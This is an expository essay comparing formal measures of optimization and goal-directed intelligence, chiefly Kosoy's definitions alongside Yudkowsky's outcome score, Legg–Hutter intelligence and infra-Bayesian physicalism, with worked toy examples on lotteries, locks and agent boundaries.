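To get C, we take logarithms of the two times, multiply each of the five quantities by a weight, and add the results. Kosoy suggested fixing the weight of program length at 1 and allowed some of the other weights to be zero. She compared running P to training a system, and running R to using the system after training.

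Because of the logarithms, searching for an answer adds about as many bits as storing it. Suppose a policy has to open a safe with a 20-bit combination. P can contain the combination, which adds 20 bits to its length, or it can try all the combinations on a simulated safe, which takes about a million steps. The base-two logarithm of a million is about 20, so with a weight of 1 on the logarithm, the search also adds about 20 bits.

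The same cost C defines a simplicity prior ζ₀ over environments with finitely many hidden states. The prior gives each program that produces such an environment a probability proportional to 2^(−C).

### The definition

A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if we can find a utility function U and a world prior ζ such that every policy π′ with expected utility at least as high as that of π satisfies

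C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g.

The policies π′ are the ones π is compared with, and they include π itself. The inequality has to hold for every π′, so the one with the lowest C(π′) determines the score. The two other terms are penalties for the explanation. C(U) applies the same measure to the utility function, which Kosoy also represents as a program that outputs circuits. One circuit keeps track of the history and another computes the reward. D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) is the penalty for the world prior.

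Suppose the simplest rival policy takes 500 bits to describe, the utility function U takes 60 and the prior ζ takes 20. The policy π then has a score of at least 420 bits. If someone finds an equally good policy that takes only 200 bits to describe, this pair of U and ζ gives a score of only 120 bits, although π hasn't changed. Another pair might give a higher score, and the definition uses the pair that gives the highest.

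A score can be positive only if a policy that does well takes more bits, counting both program length and running time, than the goal takes to specify. The commuter's goal probably fails this condition, because specifying three outcomes and their utilities takes more bits than the rule "follow the forecast". Chess is a better candidate, because its rules and the aim of winning are short to state, while playing well takes either a long program or a lot of computation. A program that searches every line of play is short, but if the search takes 2^400 steps and running time has a weight of 1, the running time adds 400 bits.

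The penalty for the prior is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in Garrabrant's proposal. Kosoy explained in reply to a question how to apply it to environments. We write ζ₀ and ζ as mixtures of the same set of environments with different weights, and take the divergence between the weights. Many such mixtures are possible, so we use the pair that gives the smallest divergence.

The penalty is zero if ζ is the same as ζ₀. It is infinite if ζ rules out a series of observations that is possible under ζ₀. The commuter who is certain of a catastrophe therefore can't earn a score from that certainty. Kosoy described the penalty as ensuring that ζ is not dogmatic.

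### A reward for copying the policy

A commenter asked whether the definition excludes contrived rewards. For any deterministic policy π, one can define a reward that the agent receives only if it has so far done exactly what π would do. The program for this reward is the program for π plus a short piece of code. Every such policy therefore seems to maximize a reward that is hardly more complex than the policy itself.

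Kosoy replied that this is why the contrived reward does not produce a positive score. Suppose π takes 500 bits to describe and the wrapper adds 10, so the utility function takes 510. Only a copy of π does as well as π under this utility function, so the simplest policy that matches it also takes 500 bits. The score from this utility function is therefore 500 − 510 = −10, even if the prior adds no bits. A high score requires a utility function with a much shorter description than the policy.

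The commenter then argued that such a utility function can't exist, since any way of shortening the reward would also shorten the policy. Kosoy answered that this is true of the contrived reward but not of others. If a 60-bit goal explains the same 500-bit policy, and no shorter policy achieves the goal as well, the policy scores 440 bits. The copying reward exists for every policy but gives a score of about zero, so a policy needs a different goal to score higher.

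### The version without computational limits

In a later comment, Kosoy withdrew her claim that the definition needs to account for how much computation a policy takes. The argument that the gap must be small depends on a program being able to follow the optimal policy for U and ζ. A program can do this, at least to any accuracy we choose, when U and ζ are computable. But the *Solomonoff prior*, the simplicity prior over all computable environments, is not computable, so a policy that is optimal for it may do better than any program can.

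The unbounded definition keeps the same form, with K in place of C and the Solomonoff prior as ζ₀:

K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g.

The two versions can give the same policy very different scores. Exhaustive search plays perfect chess, but its unbounded score is low because it takes only a short program. Each policy is among those it is ranked against, so its score can't exceed its own complexity.

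Kosoy called a policy π *perfectly goal-directed* if g is infinite, which means that no computable policy has expected utility as high. Such a policy must be uncomputable, since otherwise its own finite complexity would make g finite. It must also be optimal. If a better policy existed, we could write its responses for the first n steps into a table and act arbitrarily afterwards. For large enough n, discounting makes the later steps matter so little that the table would also have higher expected utility than π. The table is a computable policy, so g would be finite.

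In the bounded version, a perfect score means that no finite automaton does as well. Kosoy noted that raising the penalties on time and memory can lower a score by at most a constant, because it penalizes rival policies too. She also thought, without giving a proof, that a policy with a perfect score under low penalties keeps it under higher ones. If only one resource is penalized, the lowest penalty at which a policy's score becomes perfect gives another measure of its intelligence.

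### Policies in place of outcomes

Kosoy added to the note that when U and ζ are fixed, g is "essentially the same as Yudkowsky's definition of optimization power". The policy takes the place of the outcome, and 2^(−C) is the measure.

The calculation follows the same steps as Yudkowsky's. We rank policies by expected utility, give each a weight of 2^(−C), and consider those that rank at least as high as π. If the simplest of them has C = 500 bits, its weight is 2^−500, and the negative base-2 logarithm of that weight is 500. The terms we subtract for U and ζ are the same for every policy when the pair is fixed, so they don't change the ranking.

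The match is not exact, because Yudkowsky's formula adds up the weights of all the rivals, while Kosoy's definition uses only the cheapest one.

Like the simplicity prior over outputs, the change of measure addresses Tyler's complaint about the size of the space, because always printing 0 is a simple policy on any printer. It also addresses Armstrong's problem with gambles, because the ranking uses expected utility and the best computable policy has positive weight.

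*Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, a post from December 2020, also measures optimization in bits over policies. It first rewrites Yudkowsky's score to apply to actions instead of outcomes. To score a whole AI model, it then uses a *quantilizer*, a system that chooses at random from the best fraction q of some distribution. A model's score is minus the base-two logarithm of the largest fraction at which a quantilizer does at least as well as the model. The post says "smallest" instead of "largest", which must be a mistake, because choosing from a narrower top group never does worse.

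The quantilizer score compares a policy with the average of a top group instead of the group's worst member. For the commuter's four equally likely policies, following the forecast still scores 2 bits, but always taking the bus scores 0.42 bits instead of 1. The top three policies have an average expected utility of 6, the same as the bus, so q is 3/4. Any policy no better than a random draw scores zero.

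The post aimed to test whether a training procedure is equally good at producing models for different goals. For example, if an AI system does what Google's chief executive asks but is much better at making money than at achieving the other things he values, money might crowd out the rest. For a general measure, the post recommends a universal prior that favours simple policies.

Kosoy commented that the score with a universal prior is essentially her unbounded definition with U and ζ fixed. She advised subtracting the complexity of the utility function when comparing goals, and the post's author agreed. Suppose the same 300-bit planning method can pursue any goal written into its code. With a 20-bit goal the policy takes 320 bits, and with a 200-bit goal it takes 500. Without a correction, the method seems to optimize harder for the second goal, although only the goal has become longer.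 Subtracting the goal's length gives 300 bits in both cases.

Another commenter objected to the universal prior. If someone in a very simple universe writes down a policy in a prominent place, a short program can simulate that universe and read off the policy. The policy then counts as simple even if its code fills trillions of pages. Penalizing time hardly helps, because a simulation of 2^400 steps adds only 400 bits. Penalizing memory could help more, since C doesn't take the logarithm of the memory used by the program P.

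### Comparison with Legg–Hutter intelligence

Kosoy contrasted g with an older measure that also uses a simplicity prior. Shane Legg, who criticized Yudkowsky's score in 2008, had proposed it with Marcus Hutter in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their informal definition of intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Each environment sends the agent rewards as well as observations, so it determines the goal. The formal measure is

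Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1,

where V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. Υ is therefore an average of rewards, with more weight on simple environments. It doesn't compare π with other policies.

*Universal Intelligence* gives the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A basic learner that records which actions led to rewards would score higher. Deep Blue could do much better on the bounded version of g, where a high score requires only one pair of utility function and prior for which the policy is hard to match. AIXI, an uncomputable agent that maximizes expected reward under the Solomonoff prior, has the highest possible Υ.

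Switching universal machines can change K by up to a constant, and because K is an exponent in Υ, this change multiplies the weights. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, constructed a machine that runs a chosen environment when given the single bit 1, and requires a long string of zeros before it will run most others. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have as little as we like. Dropping the preference for simplicity doesn't help. Hibbard proved that all agents have the same score in a finite version of the measure where environments never return to the same state and those of equal size count equally.

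Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, went further with a *dogmatic prior*. They chose a computable policy and constructed an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of environments until the agent deviates from that policy, then gives zero reward forever. If this environment has enough prior weight, AIXI follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. While AIXI follows the policy, it gets no evidence against the dogmatic environment, because its observations are equally likely under that environment and the usual mixture.

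For example, AIXI might follow a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, and do worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI built for one universal machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the dogmatic prior as a reason AIXI may not converge to optimal behaviour.

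Changing the machine can multiply a weight by a thousand. Because Υ lies between 0 and 1, this can turn one of the worst policies into one of the best. In Kosoy's score, g, the same change adds or subtracts about 10 bits, which hardly matters to a score of 5,000. Kosoy concluded that g changes only by a constant between machines, as K does, and that whether a policy is perfect doesn't depend on the machine.

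The invariance theorem covers K(π′) and K(U), but it applies less clearly to the divergence. A new machine can change the weights in ζ₀ by a constant factor, and if ζ makes some environments extremely improbable, the divergence can change by more than a fixed number of bits. The constant can also be large if someone designs a machine around a particular policy.

The dogmatic prior causes a more serious problem for the 2020 definition. Kosoy wrote that nobody can cheat by encoding the policy into the utility function or the prior, but the penalty for the prior doesn't prevent this. Suppose π is a table of responses, each chosen from two actions by a coin flip. In environment e, the reward is 1 on every step until the agent first departs from the table, and 0 from then on. Let ζ give e a probability of 1,023/1,024 and leave the remaining 1/1,024 to ζ₀. This prior doesn't give any environment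 a probability of 1, and its divergence from ζ₀ is at most 10 bits, however complex e is.

If rewards lose 1 per cent of their value at each step, a rival has to copy about the first 690 actions, because departing earlier loses more in e than it could gain everywhere else. Those actions were chosen by coin flips, so describing them usually takes about 690 bits. The utility function is a discounted sum of rewards, which has a short description. An arbitrary table can therefore score hundreds of bits, or thousands if the discount is 0.1 per cent.

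The divergence penalizes ζ for taking weight away from ζ₀, but not for the complexity of what ζ adds. A penalty on the full description of the prior, as in Kosoy's 2023 measure, would also count the copy of the table inside e.

### Kosoy's conjectures

Kosoy followed the definition with a list of five problems. The first is a conjecture that chance is unlikely to produce intelligence. Following a random policy is equivalent to drawing a deterministic policy from some distribution and following that. She conjectured that the average g of the policies drawn is at most proportional to the complexity of the random policy. Flipping coins is a very simple policy, so the deterministic policies it produces should have low scores on average. The dogmatic example contradicts this under her definition of the penalty for the prior, since nearly every such deterministic policy can get an arbitrarily high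 score, so the conjecture needs a stricter penalty.

The second problem is to find a hierarchy of intelligence, an increasing series of levels with at least one policy strictly between each level and the next. Two more problems are to determine how hard it is to compute g, given either a policy's program or only the ability to query its actions, and how hard it is to produce a policy with a given g.

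The fifth is a conjecture that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs. Suppose a policy has a very high score with U and ζ, and an equally high score with a different pair. Under the conjecture, an optimal policy for the second pair is also nearly optimal for U and ζ, so someone who inferred the wrong pair from the agent's behaviour could still serve its real goal.

Kosoy considered this especially important for AI alignment because it opposes Stuart Armstrong's thesis, set out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), that behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences. She later said she thought her formal statement was false but that a different version might work.

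A commenter objected that even a true version wouldn't identify U, since two different utility functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replied that she wanted to produce behaviour that serves the agent's unknown goal, which doesn't always require knowing exactly what the goal is. If the agent is already optimal, for example, we can just copy it. The hard case is an agent that does as well as its limited computing power allows. She hoped to extend the approach to such agents, so that a system with more computing power could serve the same goal better.

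## The same problems scored over outcomes and over policies

Small problems with exact answers show where the outcome score and the policy score differ. The three problems below use invented numbers and don't come from Yudkowsky, Kosoy or their commenters. In each, we know the utility function and the environment. The policy score is a tail probability in bits, without Kosoy's deductions for the complexity of the goal and the world prior.

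### A lucky gambler

A machine has two levers. The safe lever always pays 0.6. The lottery lever pays 1 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise pays nothing. Utility equals the payment, and the baseline picks a lever by tossing a fair coin.

Under this baseline, a payment of 1 has probability 1/2 × 1/1,000, or 1/2,000. A gambler who pulls the lottery lever and wins therefore has an outcome score of log₂(2,000), or 10.97 bits. A gambler who pulls the safe lever receives 0.6. The baseline does at least as well with probability 1/2 + 1/2,000, so the outcome score is just under 1 bit.

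The policy scores rank the two levers in the opposite order. Pulling the lottery lever has an expected utility of 0.001, compared with 0.6 for the safe lever. Any lever the coin picks is at least as good as the lottery lever, so pulling the lottery lever scores 0 bits. The coin picks the safe lever half the time, so pulling the safe lever scores 1 bit.

The gambler's 10.97 bits correctly measure how rare the payment is. But 9.97 of them come from the machine's draw, which the gambler didn't control, and only 1 comes from the choice of lever.

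*Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages the outcome score over an action's possible results, which removes most of the luck. The lottery lever then scores 10.97 bits one time in a thousand and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.011 bits. But the average can favour the worse action. Suppose the lottery lever pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Payments of 1, 0.6 and 0 now have baseline probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so gambling averages 1 bit and the safe lever scores 0.42, even though gambling has an expected utility of only 0.5 and the safe lever pays 0.6. The policy scores are still 0 for gambling and 1 for the safe lever. If the safe lever paid 0.4, gambling would be the better choice and the policy scores would swap, but the averaged outcome scores would not change.

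Repeating the choice is a better way to reduce the effect of luck. In this version, the original odds apply, someone pulls a lever 100 times and cares about the total, and the baseline tosses its coin before every pull. Always choosing the safe lever brings in 60. The baseline can match that only by choosing the safe lever almost every time, or by winning the lottery often enough to cover its losses. The probability is about 2.4 × 2^(−100), which gives an outcome score of 98.7 bits. The policy score is 100 bits, because all 100 tosses have to pick the safe lever. A gambler who always pulls the lottery lever and wins once collects a total of 1, which the baseline is nearly certain to beat, so both scores are about 0. A single result is weak evidence about the policy behind it, but over a long series of results the two scores become close.

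### An environment that does the work

Suppose a system has 1,024 equally weighted possible final states and reaches the best one whatever anybody does. That outcome scores 10 bits. The policy score is 0, because every policy has the same expected utility, so a random policy always does at least as well as the one we are judging.

An outcome score can give the same answer, so this isn't a clear advantage for policies. We can draw policies at random, run each one in the environment, and use the resulting distribution over final states as the baseline. The best state then has probability 1, so reaching it scores 0 bits. The original baseline was wrong because it treated all states as equally likely, and we can replace it without ranking policies.

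*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), a post from a research camp on AI safety, builds a baseline in a similar way from a single reference agent, which may be one that does nothing. Running this agent in the environment gives the probability of each state at each moment. The post also describes a container of gas that starts with one type of molecule in one half and mixes by itself. If we prefer higher entropy, the gas moves steadily up our ordering, although no part of the system is responsible. With a baseline obtained by letting the gas run, a bystander who prefers higher entropy but does nothing scores no bits.

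The same baseline can also separate the person's contribution from the environment's. Suppose the environment always narrows the 1,024 states to the best eight, and a person picks one of those. Reaching the best state scores 10 bits when all states have equal weight, but only 3 bits when compared with the outcomes of random choices. The policy that picks the best state also scores 3 bits, and the environment accounts for the other 7.

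A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* described two buttons. One produces the best possible world by the presser's standards, and the other produces a taco. Counting possible worlds gives the first button far more bits, though both are equally easy to press. Against a baseline of pressing one of the two buttons at random, the first button scores 1 bit and the taco button scores 0.

The commenter also observed that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and suspected that finding the right default distribution was most of the problem. Running random policies produces a default distribution that reflects this difference, since random wandering leads to a taco more often in Berkeley. But it requires a model of the place and a decision about what counts as random wandering. The score also still depends on the surroundings, so a person who could find a taco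 anywhere scores more bits in the desert than in Berkeley without being any more skilled.

### A lock with a ten-bit code

A lock has a code of ten binary digits and allows one attempt. Opening it is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. If the baseline enters each of the 1,024 codes with equal probability, the policy of entering the right one scores 10 bits.

A toy simplicity prior could assign probability 1/8 to the code of ten zeros and spread the other 7/8 evenly over the remaining 1,023 codes, so each has probability 7/8,184. Opening a lock whose code is all zeros now scores 3 bits, and opening any other lock scores log₂(8,184/7), or about 10.2 bits.

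The locks are mechanically identical, but the all-zeros lock scores less because a simple rule is more likely to open it by accident. Probabilities must add up to 1, so giving this code more probability leaves less for the others, and each of the other locks scores 0.19 bits more than it did with equal probabilities. A full simplicity prior would do the same on a larger scale, also lowering the scores of locks whose codes have alternating digits or other patterns.

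If the lock allows unlimited attempts and utility depends only on whether it ever opens, a short program that tries every code keeps the score low, as exhaustive search does in chess. If utility is higher when the lock opens sooner, as with Kosoy's discounted rewards, a policy that knows the code can still score many bits. Kosoy described a similar game in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme. An agent enters a password one digit at a time, and a wrong password sends it back to the start. Each extra digit roughly doubles the time needed to find the password but adds only about one bit to the description of the game.

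Ranking policies can also overrate random guessing on the lock. Choosing among the 1,024 codes with equal probability gives an expected utility of 1/1,024, which is higher than that of the 1,023 policies that always enter a wrong code. Against a baseline of fixed codes, guessing therefore scores 10 bits, the same as knowing the answer. Kosoy's 2023 definition excludes this case because it applies only to policies that choose a definite action after every history.

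### Where the two scores agree

The table compares the policy score with two versions of the outcome score. One weights all possible outcomes equally, and the other uses the outcomes of random policies as its baseline.

| Case | Outcome score, equal weights | Outcome score, random policies | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery lever, wins | 1.58 | 10.97 | 0 |
| Lottery lever, loses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
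| Safe lever | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Best of 1,024 states arrives anyway | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock opened, all codes equally likely | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| All-zeros lock, toy simplicity prior | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Any other lock, toy simplicity prior | 1 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

The last two columns differ only for the winning gambler and, slightly, for the safe lever. This is because the two scores can differ only when results are uncertain. If neither the policies nor the environment involve chance, each policy leads to exactly one outcome, and its expected utility is the utility of that outcome. A random policy then does at least as well as the one we are judging exactly when its outcome is at least as good, so the two tail probabilities are equal and the scores match.

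The locks show why the baseline should still draw on policies. A simplicity prior over outcomes would give "the lock is open" the same probability whatever the code, because that description doesn't mention the code. Under a prior over policies, the probability depends on how the lock is opened, because a policy's description has to include that. An outcome score can take the method into account only by running the policies.

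### Utilities in place of an ordering

The better treatment of chance requires utilities, while the outcome score needs only an ordering of outcomes. If we change the utility numbers but still give better outcomes higher numbers, the set of outcomes at least as good as the actual one stays the same. The outcome score therefore stays the same too, whether or not we average it. *Optimisation Measures* uses this fact to prove that Yudkowsky's score doesn't depend on the zero or the unit of the utility scale.

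A policy score is guaranteed to stay the same only if the changes to the utilities are changes of zero and unit, which are called *positive affine changes*. Other changes can reverse the ranking of the policies. Suppose the gambler values the jackpot at 1,000 instead of 1. The three payments keep the same order, so the outcome scores don't change. But the lottery lever now has an expected utility of 1, which is higher than the safe lever's 0.6, so gambling scores 1 bit and the safe lever scores 0.

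To see why no other kind of change is always harmless, take three outcomes with utilities 0, s and 1. A lottery that gives the best outcome with probability s, and otherwise gives the worst, has an expected utility of s. It ties exactly with getting the middle outcome for certain. If a function f changes the utilities without disturbing any comparison between gambles, it has to preserve this tie:

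f(s) = s · f(1) + (1 − s) · f(0).

This is the equation of a straight line, so f is affine. In a particular problem, other changes may also leave the policy scores the same. In the original example, the safe lever could be worth as little as 0.002 without changing either policy score, because that is still more than the lottery's 0.001. In a problem without chance, any order-preserving change leaves the policy scores the same.

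A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asked Kosoy about a conjecture on inferring an agent's utility function. Applying an increasing but non-linear function to U leaves the maximum in the same place, so the reader asked whether the two versions should count as the same. Kosoy said no, because the change alters expected values. Both versions have the same best history, but they can have different best policies when a policy's results are uncertain.

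Without utilities, many comparisons between agents can't be settled. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* considers one agent that reaches the best state half the time and the third-best otherwise, and another that reaches either the second-best or the fourth-best. If the second agent reaches the second-best state no more than half the time, the first is better under any utilities that fit the ordering. If it does so nine times in ten, the ordering alone doesn't determine which agent is better.

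One option in the post is to use outcome scores as the missing numbers. We score each state in bits against the reference agent and add up the expected scores over time. This ranks the agents, but by how rarely the reference agent reaches each state rather than by how much anyone values that state. In the generous version of the lottery, gambling would still score higher than the safe lever, 1 bit against 0.42, if the safe payment were 0.99.

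An ordering of states also causes trouble over time, because we can't average positions in a ranking. We can instead judge a course of events by its best, worst or median state. Judging by the best state favours an agent that reaches a peak once and then lets everything collapse, and judging by the worst favours one that merely prevents decline. In a comment the post quotes, Altair proposes judging only the later state, because if an agent cares that something happened earlier, its memory of it will be part of that state. This doesn't work once we separate the agent from its environment and rank only the environment's states, as the post does.

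### Beliefs about the world and unseen choices

Opening the lock scored 10 bits when the judge knew the code. If she instead considers all 1,024 codes equally likely, entering any code has an expected utility of 1/1,024 under her world prior, so every policy scores 0 bits. This includes the policy of a burglar who has bribed a guard for the code and opens the lock at the first attempt.

The outcome score does better here. The same judge expects a random code to open the lock with probability 1/1,024, so when she sees the lock open she awards 10 bits. She would award a lucky guesser the same. An outcome score credits both luck and knowledge, while a policy score credits knowledge only if the world prior includes what the agent knows. Yudkowsky raised this difficulty in 2008 about judging the plans of a better-informed mind.

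Counting outcomes with equal weights requires no beliefs about how the world works, but building a baseline by running policies does. An outcome score can therefore avoid a prior over worlds only by keeping the crude equal-weight baseline, under which doing nothing scored 10 bits.

To score a policy, we also have to know what it would do in situations that never arise, whereas to score an outcome we only have to observe the result. The commuter's two-day problem has 18 possible histories, and watching her for two days shows what she does after only two of them. The other 16 choices remain unknown, so 65,536 policies fit what we saw, and their expected utilities may differ greatly. Yudkowsky's sixth remark in *Measuring Optimization Power* allows for repeated measurement, which helps with situations that recur but not with ones that never come up. Kosoy acknowledges that these unobserved choices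 are a serious difficulty for her plans, in which an AI system would infer its user's goals from the user's policy.

### The boundary between agent and environment

We have to decide where the agent ends before we can say what a policy responds to and what it controls. Counting outcomes doesn't require this, so we can say that the mixing gas has moved up an ordering without deciding which part of it, if any, is the agent.

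Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency depends on choices that the system itself doesn't settle. They start from a definition of agency with four conditions: the system has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires such a choice. A *reference frame* is the set of all four choices.

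Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary between agent and environment with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may be part of how the person acts and senses, or just another object in the surroundings. Similarly, if a learning program processes its observations with a neural network, we can count the whole network and the random-number generator as the agent, or only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues point out, citing earlier work by Nan Jiang, that the optimal policy can depend on where we draw the boundary.

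The other conditions depend on similar choices:

- *Source of action.* Whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on which variables we include in the model.
- *Goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can be said to want 20 degrees. To exclude such goals we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
- *Adaptation.* A policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts. It is not adaptive if we regard the policy as one fixed rule.

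Kosoy's penalty for complex utility functions is one way to make the choice about goals, but her definition takes the boundary as given.

The lock shows how much the score can depend on where the agent's boundary is drawn. Suppose the burglar carries the code on a slip of paper. If the agent is the man and the slip, his policy is to enter one particular code, which scores 10.2 bits under the toy simplicity prior. If the agent is the man alone, his policy is to read the slip and enter whatever code it shows. Because this rule is simple, suppose the prior gives it a probability of 1/16, taken from the codes other than all zeros. Hardly any other policy opens the lock, so the score is about 4 bits. With a 1,000-digit code, the score would be about 1,000 bits if the slip is part of the agent and still about 4 if it isn't. The effect of moving the boundary therefore has no fixed limit, whereas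 changing the universal machine changes the complexity of every policy by at most a fixed constant.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical. They don't define a reference frame mathematically, prove their main claim or give a rule for choosing a frame. They suggest choosing the frame that best predicts or explains a system's behaviour, but leave the details to later work. They also concede that the boundary may be different in kind from the other conditions, since moving it could just mean asking about a different system. On that view, the man and the man with the slip are two agents, so it isn't paradoxical that their scores differ, but we still have to specify which agent we mean.

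*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But a quantity can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and everyone can agree on both figures. The objection has more force against comparisons between frames, because physics has a formula for converting one speed into the other, and Abel and colleagues offer nothing comparable for agency.

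*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a different problem. If a system is an individual only because an outside agent draws its boundary, something else has to draw that agent's boundary, and so on without end. The paper then studies how a system initiates its actions, but doesn't explain how a system could determine its own boundary. The regress matters to anyone who wants a definition of agency that holds without observers, but someone computing a policy score can stop it by stating which boundary she is using.

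The boundary also affects what counts as a simple world. A world prior like Kosoy's favours environments with short descriptions in terms of the agent's observations, whereas physicists look for short equations about particles or fields. Kosoy points out that predicting the colours at each point on a person's retina would take far more complicated equations. She calls this problem *cartesian privilege*, because such an agent's hypotheses give its own position in the universe a special status, and she is trying to remove it in a separate line of research.

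## 2021 and 2022: Scoring source code and inferring what it wants

In November 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel published *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a framework in which an agent's own viewpoint has no special status. It includes a new policy score, *physicalist intelligence*, which applies to a program's source code. In 2022, Kosoy used this score in a proposal for working out what a person wants.

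In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explained the problem with a privileged viewpoint to Daniel Filan by imagining a towel thrown over an AI system's camera. If the system describes the world in terms of what its camera shows, it could suppose that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel goes black. This adds very little to the length of its hypothesis, so a simplicity prior still gives it significant probability. An exception for one camera would add far more length to a description of the whole universe.

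Kosoy and Appel's agent describes the universe from the outside. It knows its own source code, looks for places where the universe runs that code, and expects to observe whatever inputs the code receives there.

### Which programs the universe runs

A hypothesis in this framework covers both the state of the physical world and the output of every program. An agent with limited computing power can be unsure about either. The universe counts as running a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

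Suppose a robot turns left with probability 0.9 if a certain program outputs 0, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 1. The two distributions over left and right turns overlap by 0.3, and the remaining 0.7 of the probability depends on the output. Kosoy and Appel's *bridge transform* then gives a probability of at most 0.3 that the program is not running.

This only works if the agent can treat a program's output as uncertain. An agent certain that 2 + 2 = 4 can't ask how the world would look if the answer were 5. Kosoy says that the construction fails with ordinary probability distributions, because nearly every program then counts as running. "Infra-Bayesian" in the name refers to her solution, which represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions and judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set.

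The framework uses *loss*, which is utility with the sign reversed. Loss depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. Kosoy and Appel didn't base it on physical states because each physical theory describes those in its own terms. A loss function can also refer to the agent's own source code, so it can express goals like "make me happy", which depend on who is pursuing them, as well as goals like "make Alice happy", which don't.

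### The score of a program

Let G be a program, ⌜G⌝ its source code and G* the policy it implements. Given a baseline ξ over policies, its physicalist intelligence is

g(G) = −log₂ Pr [ loss(⌜G⌝, π) ≤ loss(⌜G⌝, G*) ], for a policy π drawn from ξ.

Here loss(⌜G⌝, π) is the worst-case expected loss if the program with this source code acted as π would. The calculation also uses a prior ζ, now a distribution over hypotheses about the whole universe. Kosoy and Appel suggested simplicity priors for both ξ and ζ.

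This definition is closer to Yudkowsky's sixth remark than the 2020 one. It adds up the probabilities of all policies that do at least as well, instead of using only the simplest one, and it subtracts nothing for the complexity of the goal or the prior.

Judging policies by their worst case can change the ranking. Suppose a program makes the commuter's decisions, the baseline makes her four policies equally likely, and her only hypothesis is that the forecaster is anywhere from 50 to 80 per cent accurate. Following the forecast has a worst-case expected utility of 5.5, while always taking the bus has an expected utility of 6 at any accuracy. Always taking the bus therefore scores 2 bits, and following the forecast scores 1. Following the forecast ranked higher, with an expected utility of 6.25, when she gave equal odds to 50 and 80 per cent accuracy.

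Two programs can implement the same policy and still have different scores. Suppose one program controls the gates of a dam, and another, written separately, applies the same rule on an office computer connected to nothing. If the loss is flood damage, replacing the first program's policy changes the loss greatly, but replacing the second's has no effect, so every policy ties and the second program scores 0 bits.

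We can therefore use source code to locate the agent, but we still have to choose which program to score, just as we had to decide whether the burglar's slip of paper was part of him. Kosoy also pointed out that a policy in this framework includes the calculations a program requests from the computer it runs on. She compared these calculations to conscious thoughts. Two systems can therefore have different policies even if they act identically on the outside world.

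The definition of "acting as π would" is tentative. Someone could run G with fake memories, and Kosoy and Appel didn't want to hold G responsible for its choices in that case, because an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. They therefore replace G's choice only after histories that G has actually experienced. In 2021 their one result supporting this rule was that it ignores what a policy would do after histories that the policy itself makes impossible.

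### Why no program has an infinite score

Under the 2020 definition, only uncomputable policies could be perfectly goal-directed. Physicalist intelligence applies only to programs, so it is not defined for those policies. Under a simplicity prior, a program's score is always finite, because it can exceed the complexity of the program's policy by at most a constant.

Kosoy and Appel considered extending the definition to agents that no single program can describe. The ideal agent must achieve the lowest loss available to it, but the loss can refer to the agent's source code, and the search for where the agent runs also uses that code. Improving the agent therefore changes the problem it has to solve, and they saw no obvious reason why any agent should be the best solution to its own version of the problem.

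They did expect to find programs with arbitrarily high finite scores. A program can obtain its own source code by *quining*, a standard trick for writing programs that reproduce their own text. It can then search by brute force for a policy whose loss is within a small margin of the lowest possible. As the margin shrinks, fewer policies do as well, so the score rises, provided near-optimal policies are rare. The published mathematics covers only a finite number of steps, and the proof would need a version without that limit.

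If the baseline ignored running time, these scores would rise very slowly, because the search program's score can exceed its length only by a constant, and writing a margin of 2^(−1,000,000) into the program takes at most about 30 bits.

### Goals that the framework rules out

A hypothesis can establish that the universe runs a program but not that it doesn't, because a closer look at the physical world might reveal the program running. When we judge policies by the worst case, an agent that wants to prevent some computation, such as a mind in pain, therefore has to assume that the computation may be happening whatever the agent does, and if preventing it is the agent's only goal, all its policies score the same.

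Loss functions therefore have to obey a *monotonicity principle*, which says that running more programs never makes things worse. For a selfish agent that cares only about seeing a red room and a green room, seeing both must be at least as good as seeing one, and seeing neither must be worst. Death is then the worst outcome for any selfish agent, and an extra copy of itself can never harm it. For an unselfish agent, nothing is worse than the destruction of everything it cares about.

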